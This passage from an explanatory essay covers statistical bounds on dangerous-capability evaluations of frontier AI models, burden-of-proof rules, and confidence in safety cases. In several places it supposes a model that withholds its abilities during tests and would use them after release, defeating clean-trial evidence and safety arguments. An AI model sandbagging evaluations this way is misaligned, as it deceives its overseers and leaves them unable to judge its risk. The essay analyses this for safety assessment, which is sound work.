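Experts are rarely that sure. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a description of a real safety system, answered their requests for more information and let them discuss their judgements. Three gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, so the bound is about 11%.

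Testing improves matters quickly. A model that always succeeded would have done so on the first trial, so after a clean trial the doubt can no longer rest on a rate of 1. The worst place for it is now some rate z that is high enough to be alarming but low enough to have escaped notice. After n clean trials, the expected chance of success is

[(1 − x)(1 − y)^n y + x(1 − z)^n z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n],

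and the assessor uses the z that makes this largest. The table gives some of the values that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a claim of 1 in 2,000.

| Clean trials | Bound if initially 90% confident | Bound if initially 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

After fifty clean trials, the bounds for two people with very different levels of doubt are within a factor of about two of each other. But the bound never falls below 0.05%, the rate in the original claim, because the worst prior gives no probability to any lower rate. This is a milder form of the failure to learn. Bishop and colleagues solve it by giving some prior probability to perfection, a failure rate of exactly zero. After 1,000 clean trials, the 99% expert's bound falls to 0.042% if she gave perfection a 10% chance, and to 0.003% if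 she gave it 90%.

They think an expert could defend the belief that software might be perfect if it is very simple and someone has formally verified parts of it. Nobody can offer this kind of evidence for a frontier model, because its abilities come from training, not from a design an engineer can check. An evaluator would need other grounds for giving a substantial prior to the claim that a model cannot do something.

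A second, weaker claim can also help before any testing. Strigini (2025) points out that safety analyses often contain material for a backup claim in case the main claim proves wrong. Suppose the 99% expert is certain that the success rate is no more than 1 in 100, even if she is wrong about 1 in 2,000. Her 1% doubt then allows for a success rate of at most 1% instead of 100%, so the bound drops from 1.05% to 0.06%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a similar assumption but consider it harder to defend.

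The worst prior depends on the question. In the table's example of 50 clean trials and 99% confidence, the worst rate for the next attempt is about 2%. Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for a series of future attempts. By their formula, the worst rate for the next 1,000 attempts is about 0.35%, and the chance of at least one success is at most 40%. Applying the 0.057% bound to each of the 1,000 attempts would give 44%. That error is on the safe side, but it shows that an assessor can't calculate one cautious number and reuse it for every question.

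All these improvements depend on the tests being representative of real use. If the 1% doubt is that the model withholds its ability in tests and would succeed every time after release, clean trials are no evidence against that possibility, so no number of them will bring the bound below 1%. Small departures from independence between trials can also change the conservative result significantly, according to earlier work cited by Salako and Muhammad.

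### Setting the burden of proof

Kaur derives the amount of evidence a decision needs from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if

P(dangerous) × cost of release ≤ P(safe) × cost of delay.

Dividing both sides by P(safe) and by the cost of release shows that the odds of danger must be no higher than 1/L. Since the odds after testing are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, that ratio must be at most

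1 / (L × prior odds).

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 1/100 or lower. The table shows how many clean trials this takes when a dangerous model causes harm in 1 in 100 trials and an acceptable one in 1 in 200. Kaur works through the case of even odds and L = 100, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Prior odds of danger | Clean trials if L = 100 | Clean trials if L = 1,000 |
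|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 to 10 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 to 100 | None | 458 |

Someone whose prior odds of danger are 1 to 100 may release the model without testing it if L is 100, so the prior determines the decision. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the prior odds in a rule. If the rule sets even odds, a developer who thinks danger is very unlikely still has to produce 915 clean trials or persuade the regulator with evidence that the odds should be lower. The two sides don't have to agree on a prior, but the developer has the burden of proof.

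A requirement of 915 trials without a harmful output can be hard to meet, because even a model with the acceptable harm rate has only a 1% chance of passing. If a dangerous model causes harm in only 1 in 10,000 trials, Kaur's formula requires 92,097 trials without harm.

High stakes can also make a disagreement about priors irrelevant. In the example of 20 failures, the trusting evaluator put the odds of "can, but withholds" to "cannot" at 1 to 16, and the suspicious evaluator put them at 3 to 4. The number of failures does not affect these odds. If L is 100, both evaluators' odds are above the limit of 1 to 100, so neither would release the model without another kind of evidence or a safeguard. If L is 10, the limit is 1 to 10, and only the trusting evaluator would release the model.

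The value of L is disputable. A delay costs the developer revenue, while the public bears most of the harm from a dangerous release, so the two may estimate L very differently. If L is a million, because a release could kill thousands of people, hardly anyone could be confident enough to release any capable model, and the rule would no longer distinguish between models.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" an ability

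Developers sometimes respond to this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous before they know it is. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, and decided only later that the model had. Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, since no test can show that a model lacks an ability under every possible method of elicitation. A company that uses the phrase for some models and not others must have some idea of how probable an ability has to be before it matters. By Kaur's rule, the cut-off would be about 1% if L is 100. Another company might use the phrase only when it thinks the probability is at least 20%. OpenAI published no probability for Astra, so outsiders can't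 tell how much of its caution came from test results and how much from a prior.

That omission matters little when a company decides to be careful, because it only has to show that the danger is not negligible. It matters more when a company declares a model safe enough, because the probability of danger then has to be low. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post about the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. It says this is especially troubling for biology and hacking, where the models' scores often look strong.

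UK AISI, the government institute that built the simulated network Astra broke into, has published a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The institute thinks the argument is good for systems with low capabilities, but that it deserves less confidence as test results approach the danger threshold. This makes sense because a model that fails at all hacking tasks would need an enormous improvement in elicitation to become dangerous, while one just below the threshold might need only better prompts.

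### Confidence in a whole safety argument

Test results are usually only one part of the case for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one whose main claim is that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This claim depends on two others, that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each needs further support, and the argument fails if any necessary part is wrong.

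Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident an assessor must be in each part of a small fragment of this argument, with seven components, to be 95% confident in the whole. The answer was 99.3%. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, and

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95.

Adding up the doubts gives almost the same result. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, and the total doubt can't exceed that sum even if the components are related. An assessor who is 95% confident in each component can claim only about 70% for the whole if the components are independent, and as little as 65% if they aren't.

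Barrett and colleagues expect that such high confidence in each part would be very hard to achieve, especially where it depends on predictions, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts. They suggest that several arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But a model that withholds its abilities could undermine both arguments at once if they relied on its behaviour in tests.

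The probabilities for the parts also need a source. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models act as the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panel members normally give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. They value the method because others can reproduce it. But a reproducible number can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, though they thought that trying to improves a safety case. They also recommend that people outside the company search the argument for flaws.

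Barnett and Thiergart argued in an earlier paper that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case. Two especially common assumptions are that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones appear. Both are in effect priors. Stating them would make them easier to criticize but wouldn't justify them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify the second, since a precursor and the dangerous ability might appear together.

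They do think that developers could in principle defend a narrower claim about misuse by people. An evaluator doesn't need to know everything a model could do if she can show that she is better than any likely attacker at bringing out its abilities. She might be able to use a version of the model without safety training, or train the model specifically for the dangerous task, while attackers can do neither. If she still can't get the model to do the task, that is good evidence that attackers will fail too. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model's parameters, and the argument doesn't cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its evaluators never managed to bring out.
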